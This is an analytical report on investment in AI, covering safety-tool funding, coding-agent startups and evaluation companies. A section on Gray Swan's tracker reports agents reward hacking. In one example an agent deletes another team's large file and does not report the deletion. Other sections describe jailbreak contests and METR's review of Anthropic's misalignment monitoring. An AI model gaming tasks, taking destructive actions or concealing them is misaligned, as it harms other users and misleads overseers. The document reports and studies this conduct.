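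Recent figures also change as databases find more deals. International Business Times reports that third-quarter funding was 25% lower than second-quarter funding, which implies a second-quarter total of about $212 billion. Crunchbase had put that total at $205 billion in July.

Small deals are often the last to appear in funding data, so the sharp drop in the number of deals that Dominguez (2026) reports in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* may shrink as more deals are added. PitchBook counts 9,646 American deals in the first half of 2026, already more than half of the 16,348 it counts for 2025.

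The announced figures for the largest rounds can overstate the new money raised. Investors had already committed $15 billion of the $65 billion that Anthropic announced in May, so only $50 billion was new. Laboratories also receive some rounds in instalments, so money announced in one year may arrive in a later one.

Shares of funding can mislead during a boom, because a category's share can fall while the amount it receives holds steady. In PitchBook's American figures, deals under $100 million fell from 43.8% of venture money in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025 and 12.5% in the first half of 2026. Yet these deals raised money at a similar pace throughout, with about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51 billion in the first half of 2026.

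Fritjofsson and Sellers (2026) argue in *Four AI giants just raised $188 billion* that the giant funding rounds don't compete directly with early-stage investments. They work for Creandum, a venture firm that wants founders to keep pitching, but the dollar amounts support their argument.

### Counting the companies that sell safety tools

The general databases have no category for safety tools, so the best available counts come from publishers with a commercial interest in the market. *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026) is by New Market Pitch, which sells market reports to founders and investors. It covers share sales with a public size of at least $300,000, by companies that devote more than 80% of their activity to AI safety. It excludes grants, acquisitions, general cybersecurity companies and the laboratories that train the most capable models. New Market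 Pitch names every company, so readers can check its totals.

The table shows the total raised in those rounds for each category, with the number of deals in brackets. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

| Category | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and governance platforms | $135 million (8) | $254 million (9) | $41 million (3) |
| Evaluation | $103 million (4) | $124 million (5) | $153 million (2) |
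| Monitoring | $78 million (3) | $100 million (1) | $88 million (2) |
| Model robustness, including interpretability | None | $100 million (3) | $150 million (1) |
| Guardrails | $51 million (4) | $21 million (3) | None |
| Red teaming | $3 million (1) | $28 million (4) | $7 million (1) |
| All safety tools | $369 million (20) | $626 million (25) | $439 million (9) |

Funding rose by 70% between 2024 and 2025. By May 2026, the year's funding was more than four times what it had been at the same point in 2025. Most of the increase came from LMArena, Goodfire and WitnessAI, which raised 81.5% of the 2026 money.

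The 2025 total is also weaker evidence of venture investors' interest in safety tools than it looks. Airia's founder backed its $100 million round, a sixth of the total, but no leading venture firm did. Airia and nexos.ai, which raised $35 million, also sell software that coordinates a company's use of different AI models, so safety is only part of what their customers buy. On the other hand, the list leaves out rounds of undisclosed size and safety products from larger security vendors.

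Little of the money clearly went to tools that mainly protect outsiders. The best example in 2025 was Irregular, which tests leading models for misuse in cyberattacks. It raised $80 million, about 13% of the total. Most of the other companies help businesses keep their data safe, meet legal requirements or find out whether their AI products work.

The guardrail figures depend heavily on how companies are categorized. New Market Pitch lists no guardrail deals in early 2026 and takes this as a sign that the category is losing momentum, because buyers increasingly expect guardrails as part of a larger product. But it puts each company in only one category. AIM Intelligence sells guardrails but appears under red teaming. OpenBox AI, which enforces rules while AI agents run, appears under risk platforms, and WitnessAI, which controls what employees and agents do with AI, appears under monitoring.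 Counting those three as guardrail companies would raise the category's early 2026 funding from nothing to $70 million, more than in all of 2024.

New Market Pitch has also published a conflicting total. Its *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market* (2026) counts $817 million in 33 deals from the beginning of 2025 to March 2026, while the 33 deals in the other list for that period add up to about $1.06 billion. The two editions define the market in similar words, so a reader of only one would have no reason to suspect a difference of about $240 million.

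Paladin Capital Group, which invests in AI and security companies, published a higher estimate for 2025. Its announcement, *Safety Tech Market Value Exceeded $1 Billion in 2025*, reports that "AI Safety, Security and Assurance" attracted more than $927 million. The figure comes from PUBLIC's *The International State of Safety Tech 2025* (2025), a study that Paladin commissioned. The announcement does not name any of the companies that received the money.

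The study also implies, but does not state, that the $927 million is for 2025. If so, AI took 84% of the $1.1 billion that Paladin reports for the whole safety technology sector, which would have left about $170 million for everything else, including age checks, digital identity and protection from online abuse. That is possible, but the $927 million might instead cover several years. PUBLIC also published the study on 10 December, before the year had ended.

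New Market Pitch's total is safer to use because readers can exclude companies they think shouldn't be counted. Both publishers benefit from making the market look large and growing, so their figures are more likely to overstate safety funding than to understate it.

### How small the share is

New Market Pitch's $626 million was 0.24% of the OECD's total for AI venture capital in 2025, and Paladin's $927 million was 0.36%. With Stanford HAI's larger total, the shares fall to 0.18% and 0.27%. The highest and lowest shares differ by a factor of two depending on the sources used, but all four are well below 1%.

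The choice of comparison matters more. None of the 25 safety rounds in 2025 exceeded $100 million. AI companies raised about $70 billion that year in deals of up to $100 million, and safety companies received 0.9% of that, nearly four times their share of the money raised in deals of all sizes. This is arguably a fairer comparison for companies that make testing software, because they don't need the sums that laboratories spend on computing power.

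The trend has the same problem. Measured against Stanford HAI's totals, safety tools' share of private AI investment fell from 0.24% in 2024 to 0.18% in 2025, even though they raised $257 million more. In early 2026, North American safety startups raised about $427 million, or 0.12% of the $355.9 billion that PitchBook counts for American AI companies in the first half of the year. Without the $217 billion that went to OpenAI and Anthropic, the share would have been 0.31%, so two companies' rounds can cut the share by more than half even if safety funding stays the same.

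### Whether a safety laboratory counts

Some companies that train large models also present themselves as safety organisations. Anthropic does research on interpretability and dangerous capabilities. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is named for its goal. If either company is included, its funding dominates any total for safety startups.

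Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Safe Superintelligence and another laboratory, Thinking Machines, together raised $4 billion in the second quarter, according to PitchBook's *Q3 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator* (2025). Stanford HAI puts Thinking Machines' round at $2 billion, which leaves $2 billion for Safe Superintelligence.

| What counts as safety funding in 2025 | Amount | Share of the OECD's AI total | Share of Stanford HAI's AI total |
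|---|---|---|---|
| New Market Pitch's list without Airia | $526 million | 0.20% | 0.15% |
| New Market Pitch's full list | $626 million | 0.24% | 0.18% |
| Paladin's AI category | $927 million | 0.36% | 0.27% |
| New Market Pitch's full list and Safe Superintelligence | $2.6 billion | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| New Market Pitch's full list, Safe Superintelligence and Anthropic | $15.6 billion | 6.0% | 4.5% |

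The effect was far larger in the first half of 2026, when adding Anthropic's $95 billion to the North American safety startups' $427 million would raise safety's share of American AI venture capital from 0.12% to about 27%. Safe Superintelligence raised another $5 billion in the third quarter, more than three times what all the safety startups on New Market Pitch's list had raised since the beginning of 2024.

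If the question is whether customers can buy tools to test, explain or control AI systems, it is better to leave the laboratories out. Anthropic's main product is the kind of system that such tools examine. Its investors earn their return from sales of its models, and much of its money pays for computing power, on which it spent about $6.8 billion in 2025. An investor who thought AI safety was a waste of time could still have bought Anthropic's shares because its revenue was growing.

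The rule excludes real safety work. If Anthropic spent 1% of the $13 billion on safety research, that would be $130 million, more than any startup on the 2025 list raised. At 10%, it would be $1.3 billion, twice the total for the whole list. A consistent count would include what each company spends on safety, whatever the company calls itself. It would also add part of OpenAI's and Google's spending and leave out whatever Airia spends on other things. Funding databases can't supply this figure because they record who received the money but not how they spent it.

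### Why a small share does not prove neglect

Safety spending inside AI laboratories could easily exceed what investors give to safety startups. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $23.1 billion on computing power in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. If they used 2.7% of it for safety work, that would equal the $626 million that safety startups raised, even excluding researchers' pay. The comparison overstates the startups' annual spending, because they will spread the money over several years.

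This calculation shows that the in-house explanation needs only a modest amount of safety work to be plausible, but it doesn't show that the laboratories reached 2.7%. Funding data couldn't reveal that work, because when a laboratory uses venture money to build a monitor for its own model, the databases record only an investment in a model company.

The same gap exists for AI in general, since venture data exclude what established companies and governments spend on their own projects. The OECD cites an experimental estimate that AI-related investment of all kinds in the European Union could have reached €294 billion in 2023, about 2.4 times the venture capital that AI companies raised worldwide that year. The EU estimate includes spending that venture data leave out, such as what a bank pays its own staff to test a chatbot.

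These totals also leave out donations, so a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities could double in size without changing them. The omission matters most for tools that protect outsiders, because donors have the best reason to support those.

Even a complete count of safety spending would not show whether it was too low, because nobody knows what share of spending should go to safety. That share can fall without any reduction in testing, since a test may cost about the same for a large model as for a small one. If a thorough test cost $20 million, it would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but only 0.2% to the cost of a $10 billion one. A falling share would be a reason to worry, however, if more capable models need much more testing.

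Data on individual companies are better evidence of neglect than safety's share of AI funding. The median safety round on New Market Pitch's list was $9 million in 2025, compared with $5 million for all AI deals in the OECD's data. New Market Pitch leaves out the smallest rounds, which raises its median somewhat, but safety startups that found investors don't seem to have raised unusually small amounts. The figures don't show how many others tried to raise money and failed.

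The stages of the rounds give a rough idea of whether safety startups get stuck at Series B. New Market Pitch labels 5 of its 20 rounds in 2024 as Series B or later, but only 1 of 25 in 2025 and 3 of 9 in early 2026. The dip in 2025 may be due to missing data, because six rounds that year, worth $262 million, have no stated stage. Some companies do get past Series B, but a startup disappears from the list whether it fails to raise a Series B or a larger company buys it.

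Investors may also hesitate to fund a product because they expect AI laboratories to copy it. Fritjofsson and Sellers write that "what if model companies do this?" has become a catch-all objection to startups, and that investors now favour robotics, biotechnology and other fields that are hard for a laboratory to enter. The objection applies more strongly to a startup that sells model tests than to most others, since the laboratories already run such tests on their own models. An investor who turns down such a startup for this reason has considered the product and its likely competitors, so the decision is a poor example of neglect even if the startup would have succeeded.

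## Case study: coding agents and the money behind them

Coding startups have raised billions of dollars, even though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell their own coding tools. That gives investors who worry that an AI laboratory will copy a startup's product good reason to avoid the field. The early products suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. Newer ones, called coding agents, take a request such as "let customers pay in euros", change the relevant files, run tests and correct their work until the tests pass. If investors decide which abilities AI acquires, they should have funded coding tools before models could code well and before customers paid for them.

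### Whether money or ability came first

The best-known of these startups, Anysphere, goes by the name of its product, Cursor. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, Google back $2.3B round for AI code editor startup Cursor* (2025), Cursor is a modified version of Microsoft's open-source editor VS Code, with added language models that write code and fix bugs. A rival, Cognition, makes an agent called Devin. Since July 2025 it has also owned Windsurf, an editor that competes with Cursor.

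The table compares the companies' valuations with their annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The figures are unaudited, and most come from the companies. Cognition published some in *Do it all with Devin* (2026) and a later post (2026). Others come from the companies through press reports, including Bloomberg's *Anysphere, Now Valued at $9.9 Billion, Breaks AI Revenue Records* (2025), Huxiu's *Cognition AI完成超10亿美元融资，估值达260亿美元* (2026) and Nordqvist's *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (2026).

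| Date | Event | Annualised revenue | Valuation | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anysphere launches Cursor | – | – | – |
| March 2024 | Cognition launches Devin | – | – | – |
| June 2025 | Anysphere raises $900 million | Over $500 million | $9.9 billion | 20 |
| July 2025 | Google hires Windsurf's leaders and Cognition buys the rest | – | – | – |
| November 2025 | Anysphere raises $2.3 billion | Over $1 billion | $29.3 billion | 29 |
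| May 2026 | Cognition raises over $1 billion | $492 million | $26 billion | 53 |
| August 2026 | SpaceX completes its purchase of Anysphere | $2.6 billion | $60 billion | 23 |
| September 2026 | Cognition raises over $2 billion | Almost $900 million | $48 billion | 53 |
| December 2026 | Cognition raises over $3 billion | Over $1.4 billion | $78 billion | 56 |

The $2.6 billion figure dates from June and covers only business customers. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* puts Cursor's revenue at $4 billion, perhaps because that figure includes individual subscribers. But it dates the $4 billion to 2025, while also reporting that revenue reached only $1.2 billion that year.

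Anysphere's biggest rounds came after its customers had started paying. Valuations also followed revenue fairly closely. *Cognition hit $48bn without paying a higher multiple* (Dina, 2026) reports that Cognition's valuation and revenue both nearly doubled between May and September 2026. Investors who cared only about their thesis could have raised the valuation before sales grew. Still, investors who pay 53 times revenue are paying mostly for future growth.

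Some of that revenue also began as venture capital, because Cognition's customers include AI startups such as Decagon, Modal and Mercor, which pay for Devin partly with their investors' money. Other customers, such as the bank Citi, don't need venture capital. Cognition reports that Citi has made Devin available to 14,000 engineers.

The startups didn't create most of the ability they were selling. When Cursor announced its sale to SpaceX, it credited "better models" for its progress from completing a few lines of code to handling whole jobs. *Tech Things*, a 12 Grams of Carbon blog post, argues that Cursor took off only when Anthropic's model Claude "suddenly got really good at programming". The dates fit if the blogger meant Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, a year before Cursor's maker, Anysphere, announced $500 million in annualised revenue.

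Anysphere received its large investments after the coding ability already existed, but Anthropic had to raise money before it could train Claude. Anthropic's investors were buying shares in a company that makes general-purpose models. Their money made good coding models possible, but it isn't evidence that they chose coding over other abilities.

Once the market existed, money played a different role. According to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Raises $2.3bn, Valued at $29.3bn in Series D* (2025), Anysphere, which makes Cursor, planned to spend some of its November round on training its own coding models. Sacra explains that this had become urgent because of agents that programmers can run from a command line, without an editor like Cursor.

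Nordqvist reports that a shortage of computing power had limited Anysphere's training. Cash was a lesser obstacle, since the company still had $2.7 billion at the end of January 2026, equal to 84% of what it had raised in its two big rounds of 2025. In April, SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's AI laboratory xAI two months earlier, agreed to supply the computing power. The two companies released a jointly trained model, Grok 4.6, on 12 August. By this stage investment was coming before ability, and the decisive investor was SpaceX, a company with data centres.

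### How Anysphere's and Windsurf's investors got paid

The April agreement also gave SpaceX the right to buy Anysphere for $60 billion in shares. *S-1/A#2*, the prospectus for SpaceX's stock market listing, shows that declining would have cost SpaceX $10 billion, made up of a $1.5 billion termination fee and an $8.5 billion deferred fee for services.

SpaceX paid more than venture investors were offering. Anysphere had reportedly been negotiating a round at a $50 billion valuation, which PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) calculates as 25 times its revenue at the time, compared with 30 times for the SpaceX deal. PitchBook notes that SpaceX would also get Cursor's engineers and its data on how programmers work, which it could use to improve its "lagging" Grok models. Corporate investors look for strategic benefits like these, but a venture fund would have had no use for them. SpaceX paid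 with new shares, about 3% of its total, so Anysphere's investors still had to sell them to get cash.

Windsurf's investors got cash from a deal with Google without selling it the company. In May 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* says the deal failed partly because Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology. On 11 July, news broke that Google would pay about $2.4 billion instead. Google took no shares, but it got a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology and hired about 40 people, including the chief executive, Varun Mohan, and his co-founder Douglas Chen. Three days later, Cognition announced that it had bought the rest of the company.

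In this kind of deal, the startup receives the licence fee and passes it to its shareholders as a dividend (Walker, 2025, *Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal*). Walker says large technology companies use the structure to avoid the regulatory scrutiny that a real acquisition brings.

Temkin (2025), in *More details emerge on how Windsurf’s VCs and founders got paid*, reports that half of Google's money went to the investors and half to the people it hired, including a substantial portion for the founders. The venture firm Greenoaks, which owned 20% of Windsurf, received about $500 million on an investment of $65 million. That is close to the $480 million its stake would have earned if Google had bought the whole company for $2.4 billion. Greenoaks made 7.7 times its money, close to the 7.5 times that early-stage investors in Gompers and colleagues' survey wanted on average.

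Many of the staff did worse. Google left about 200 of Windsurf's 250 employees behind, and those who had joined in the year before the deal got nothing from Google's payment. The investors left more than $100 million in the company. Cognition then bought it for an estimated $250 million, on terms that gave every employee something.

Windsurf's customers kept their product. Cognition renamed it Devin Desktop in June 2026 but promised in its *Devin Desktop FAQ* to remove nothing. Google also sells coding tools, so it might have had a motive to shut down a competitor, as some drug companies do. But Google had bought neither the product nor exclusive rights to the technology, so Cognition was free to continue it. When a startup finds no second buyer, its customers may lose their product.

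Deals like Google's also affect what investors fund. If a laboratory would like to hire a coding startup's engineers, the investors may be able to get their money back from the laboratory even if the product fails. This makes the startup a safer investment than one would guess from its sales.

### Mercor and the market for expert judgement

Laboratories also spend their investors' money on training data. Mercor started in 2023 with a recruiting tool and now pays lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers to grade models' answers. Laboratories use the grades to train and evaluate their models. Mercor's revenue reached $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to a report by the technology news site The Information, relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). About 91% of that revenue came from companies that train AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and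 Google DeepMind.

Those companies therefore paid Mercor about $559 million in six months. EconoTimes' *Mercor’s $750 Million Series D Doubles Valuation to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that Mercor raised $750 million from investors in November at a valuation of $20 billion. At that rate, the laboratories pay Mercor more in a year than its investors provided in the round, and their orders probably influence which skills it sells more than the investors do.

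Because human judgement is expensive, Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the experts. In the second quarter of 2026 it kept 33% after direct costs. This margin helps explain why investors valued Mercor in June at only about ten times its annualised revenue, compared with more than fifty times for Cognition.

Mercor has been trying to make its training less dependent on people. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, a startup that builds simulated software where models can practise tasks. For example, if a model has to file an expense claim in a copy of an accounting program, the program can record whether the claim went through, so no accountant has to read the result. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, notes that Mercor's chief executive had himself invested in Deeptune, so the purchase isn't pure evidence of what customers wanted.

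Relying on a few laboratories is risky for Mercor. Meta suspended its work with the company after a security breach in March. Mercor expects model companies to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that other businesses are now buying the same services to measure what their agents can do and how much those agents cost.

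Mercor's November round alone was larger than the $626 million that New Market Pitch counted for all safety startups in 2025. Evaluation is a large part of what Mercor sells, so investors are evidently willing to fund evaluation when it helps a model do paid work.

### Whether customers changed what laboratories trained for

In its prospectus, SpaceX explains why it wants Cursor. It calls software development strategically important for AI because of the field's well-structured data, rapid feedback and "frequent, mission-critical usage". It expects programmers' prompts, corrections and design decisions to improve its models, and coding to create steady demand for running them.

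Customers clearly mattered to this decision. Cursor already had about $2 billion in annualised revenue when SpaceX made it, and frequent use and steady demand are commercial reasons. In its prospectus, SpaceX also estimates the market for business applications of AI at $22.7 trillion, 80% of all the markets it thinks it could serve. But SpaceX wrote the prospectus for potential investors. It also came to coding late, so its reasons may differ from those of Anthropic or OpenAI, whose models could already code well.

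Foody claims more generally that laboratories "want models that do economically valuable work" and that businesses understand that work best. He sells to both groups and benefits if each believes it needs the other, but his largest customers have backed the claim by paying for expertise in law and medicine as well as in code.

SpaceX's other reasons support a rival explanation, that coding advanced because it is unusually easy to teach. A laboratory can give a model a programming problem, run tests on the program it writes, and strengthen whatever behaviour led to a pass. If running the tests costs one cent per attempt, grading 100,000 attempts costs $1,000. Grading the same number of attempts at a contract would cost $2.5 million if lawyers earning $100 an hour needed 15 minutes for each.

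Programmers have also published enormous amounts of code that models can learn from. The people who build models write code themselves, so they notice a coding model's mistakes without asking a customer, and a better model speeds up their own work. A laboratory might therefore have trained models for coding even if nobody outside had offered to pay.

### What would separate the explanations

Laboratories could largely settle the matter by publishing how they divided their computing power among coding, law, medicine and other subjects each year. If coding's share rose only after coding products earned large sums, customers probably caused the change. If it was already high when revenue was small, the ease of checking code or the researchers' own needs would explain it better. If investors steered the change, laboratories should have turned to code after raising money from investors who wanted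 it, and otherwise similar laboratories without such investors should have done so later or less.

Google doesn't depend on venture funds to pay for its models, but it still spent $2.4 billion on Windsurf's technology and staff. This suggests that a laboratory can decide to pursue coding without pressure from venture investors. Google is only a partial comparison, however, because it also took part in the startup boom by investing in Anysphere's November 2025 round, according to Bloomberg's *AI Startup Cursor Raises Funds at $29.3 Billion Valuation* (2025).

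Mathematics helps separate the effect of easy checking from that of customer demand. A computer can check a formal proof much as it can run a program's tests, but few businesses pay for proofs. Models have become very good at mathematics anyway. Easy checking therefore seems to be a powerful cause of progress even when few customers pay, although laboratories may also have hoped that mathematical skill would improve their models at other things.

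### When money and ability did not go together

Investors backed Cognition before its product could do the job well. Leading venture firms invested soon after the company introduced Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer, in March 2024. In a later outside test, Devin completed 3 of 20 real programming tasks, according to Huxiu. Devin cost $500 a month, and checking its work could take more effort than it saved.

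Cognition recovered after changing its original plan. It began to present Devin as a way to hand over tedious jobs instead of as a replacement for programmers. Buying Windsurf brought it more than 350 business customers and more than doubled its annualised revenue. Better models probably helped too. The early investors had given Cognition time, and they were lucky that the missing ability arrived within about two years.

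Investors in self-driving vehicles had to wait much longer, even though AI companies in transport had raised large sums by 2022. A coding agent that fails on most tasks can still find some customers, because a programmer can throw away bad code. A car that makes comparable mistakes can't go on sale, so its maker depends on investors' money until the car is nearly perfect.

Guardrails are useful too, but have attracted far less money. Companies that New Market Pitch classed as guardrail makers raised $21 million in 2025, less than 1% of the $3.2 billion that Anysphere raised in two rounds that year. The category is narrow, but all the safety startups on New Market Pitch's list together still raised less than Anysphere did in June.

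Guardrails share some of coding's technical advantages, because their makers can also test them cheaply and automatically, but their commercial appeal is much weaker. If a coding agent saves a tenth of an engineer's time and she earns $150,000 a year, her employer gains $15,000 a year and can see the benefit every week. A guardrail's benefit is much harder to see, as is true of other tools against rare harm. Easy checking may explain why models learned to code so quickly, but investors paid so much for coding companies because customers were paying so much for their products.

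## Case study: evaluation companies

Mercor's sales show that laboratories pay a lot for evaluation that makes their models better at paid work. They may pay much less for evaluation that reveals dangers to other people. Funding figures for "evaluation" don't show whether this is true, because the word covers four services with different customers. Public rankings compare models for anyone choosing among them. Software teams use quality testing to check whether their own AI products still work. Security testing measures how well a model can attack computer systems and how easily attackers can misuse it. The fourth service tests for abilities that could help cause a catastrophe and for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

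| Service | Main examples | Who uses the results | Who pays | Source of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model rankings | LMArena | Anyone choosing a model, and laboratories | Laboratories | Venture funds and a university's investment arm |
| Quality testing | Braintrust | Companies that build AI products | The same companies | Venture funds |
| Security testing | Irregular, Gray Swan | Laboratories and some governments | Mainly laboratories so far | Venture funds and corporate investors |
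| Tests for catastrophic abilities and misalignment | METR, Apollo Research | The public, governments and laboratories | Mainly donors; laboratories supply free access | Mostly donations |

### How a university project became a $1.7 billion company

LMArena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor to its website types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players:

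chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

On this scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the votes between them.

LMArena raised $100 million in May 2025 at a valuation of $600 million (Bort, 2026, *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*). It began charging for a service that autumn. In January 2026, it announced that it had raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion (LMArena, 2026). One of the two lead investors was UC Investments, which manages the University of California's assets, so the university now owns part of a company that grew out of its research.

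Visitors use LMArena for free, and laboratories pay to learn what the visitors prefer. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* compares the business to Nielsen, which sells television audience figures, and estimates annualised revenue of $30 million in 2025 and $100 million in June 2026. The January valuation was 57 times the 2025 estimate, a slightly higher multiple than investors paid for Cognition that year. Sacra notes that LMArena's revenue depends on how often laboratories test and release models, because customers pay according to how many votes and prompts they use.

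A laboratory would struggle to build this service itself. It would have to attract millions of people to a site that also offers its competitors' models, and few people would trust a ranking it published.

Critics doubt whether the rankings are fair. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues, some of whom worked for the model developer Cohere, reported that LMArena let certain companies privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and chance typically moved each measured rating by 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena replied that companies gain no unfair advantage by submitting more versions than others, and it invited every developer to submit more.

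New votes after a release would correct a lucky score, but private testing would still help the company learn what voters like. Voters may like flattery or a confident tone, and most visitors can't check an answer about drug doses before they vote. A high rating therefore shows that a model is popular but is weak evidence that it is safe.

Rankings have eager investors and paying customers, so none of the three explanations for scarce safety tools is needed here. But investors' enthusiasm for LMArena shouldn't count as enthusiasm for safety testing in general. The eight other evaluation and red-teaming companies in New Market Pitch's list of deals from early 2025 to March 2026 raised about $57 million in total.

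### Why software teams pay for quality tests

Braintrust's customers use its tests on their own products. Suppose an insurer could save $200,000 a year by moving its claims agent to a cheaper model. It runs 500 old claims through both models, and the cheaper one gets 15 more wrong. If the insurer handles 100,000 claims a year and each mistake costs it $50, the extra mistakes would cost $150,000 a year. The test has helped the insurer decide to switch, which would save it $50,000 a year overall. The insurer will need another test whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the data the agent looks up.

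Investors have backed quality testing beyond its early rounds. According to New Market Pitch's *AI Safety* (2026), Braintrust raised an $80 million Series B in February 2026. The growth investor ICONIQ led the round, and earlier backers including Andreessen Horowitz and Greylock invested again.

New Market Pitch's deal list counts $153 million in evaluation funding from January to May 2026, too little to include both Braintrust's round and LMArena's. The list may omit Braintrust because the company mostly sells quality control. That would be reasonable, since customers like the insurer have no commercial reason to test for dangers to outsiders.

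Braintrust sells mostly to businesses that don't train their own models, as the in-house explanation predicts. But its market doesn't fit the claim that in-house work leaves little room for startups. Laboratories can offer testing software along with their models, but a customer comparing models from several laboratories has good reason to buy that software elsewhere.

### Security tests and their few buyers

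Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, sells to AI laboratories. Its staff work inside them, measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks and developing defences before the models are released. Sequoia Capital says Irregular works with laboratories including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that Anthropic and the British government use its framework for assessing these risks.

The company had only "millions in revenue" when Sequoia led its funding in 2025. Sales to the three laboratories alone could hardly make it large enough for a big venture fund. If an acquirer paid ten times revenue, a $10 billion exit would require $1 billion in annual sales, or $333 million from each laboratory. Sequoia justifies the investment by arguing that ordinary businesses will need similar protection once they use AI more widely.

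Weak demand outside the AI labs explains the small size of this market better than investor neglect does. Investors put $80 million into a company with very little revenue, before most of the expected customers existed. In-house work probably limits the market further. Anthropic, for example, has its own team that attacks its models.

Gray Swan cheaply collects attacks that such teams would find difficult to gather. It holds public contests in which anyone can try to make AI models break their rules, then uses the successful attacks in its tests. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports prizes of $300,000 for the latest version, which concentrates on AI agents. In a contest held in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% worked, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Against the most resistant model, only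 0.3% worked. Even at that rate, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 231 tries if each try were independent.

The contests have produced 8.5 million conversations for a little over $1 million in prizes, or about 12 cents per conversation. A laboratory that hired as many people to attack its models would pay far more.

In May 2026, Gray Swan raised $40 million from investors including the venture firms Wing and Madrona and the corporate funds Snowflake Ventures and Samsung Next. New Market Pitch repeats the company's claim that every major laboratory uses its platform.

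### A public record of agents that cheat

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan began publishing some of its results in the tracker, which covers 17 tests and 78 model releases. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in how a task is scored or breaks a rule instead of doing the job properly. The test has 25 scenarios, and each agent attempts every version of a scenario five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example in which an agent had to free up space on a shared system. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

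| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures are averages over the 25 scenarios, so a single scenario in which an agent always cheated would add four percentage points to its score. The gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models is smaller than that and may mean little, but both differ from Gemini 3.8 Flash by far more than one scenario could explain.

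The tracker also measures how easily attackers can get a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. Gray Swan gives away these results, which benefit outsiders who would never pay for them. The publicity presumably helps it sell tests to companies. A commercial business can therefore sometimes fund work it couldn't sell, but how much it funds depends on how much publicity the work brings.

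Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to stop developers from training models on them. Readers must therefore trust a company whose customers include many of the laboratories it ranks. The tracker's list of changes for 2 December includes results for a model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so Gray Swan is grading at least one model that carries its own brand. The same list credits Meta on the reward-hacking test, so a laboratory with its own models seems to have contributed to that test in some way.

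### Tests that mainly benefit the public

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether AI models could cause catastrophic harm. It is a tax-exempt charity incorporated in Delaware, according to its *Privacy Notice*. Its funding comes mainly from donations, with a small contract from the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it discloses that it uses large amounts of free computing on their models. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, an AI-generated summary in a database of nonprofits, puts METR's 2025 revenue at $13.6 million. If that figure is right, LMArena raised eleven times that amount in a single funding round.

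Part of METR's work is checking what laboratories say about their own models. Anthropic's August 2026 report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

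They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

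A company that uses Claude to write software gains almost nothing from this review. The review matters to people who have to decide how far to trust Anthropic's statements, including regulators, competitors and anyone a catastrophe might harm, but METR has no way to charge them for it.

The review was seriously limited because Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could block publication or remove passages, though it did neither. METR has since gained much better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people now work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent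 chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions under the new terms, though it can still require them to remove sensitive information.

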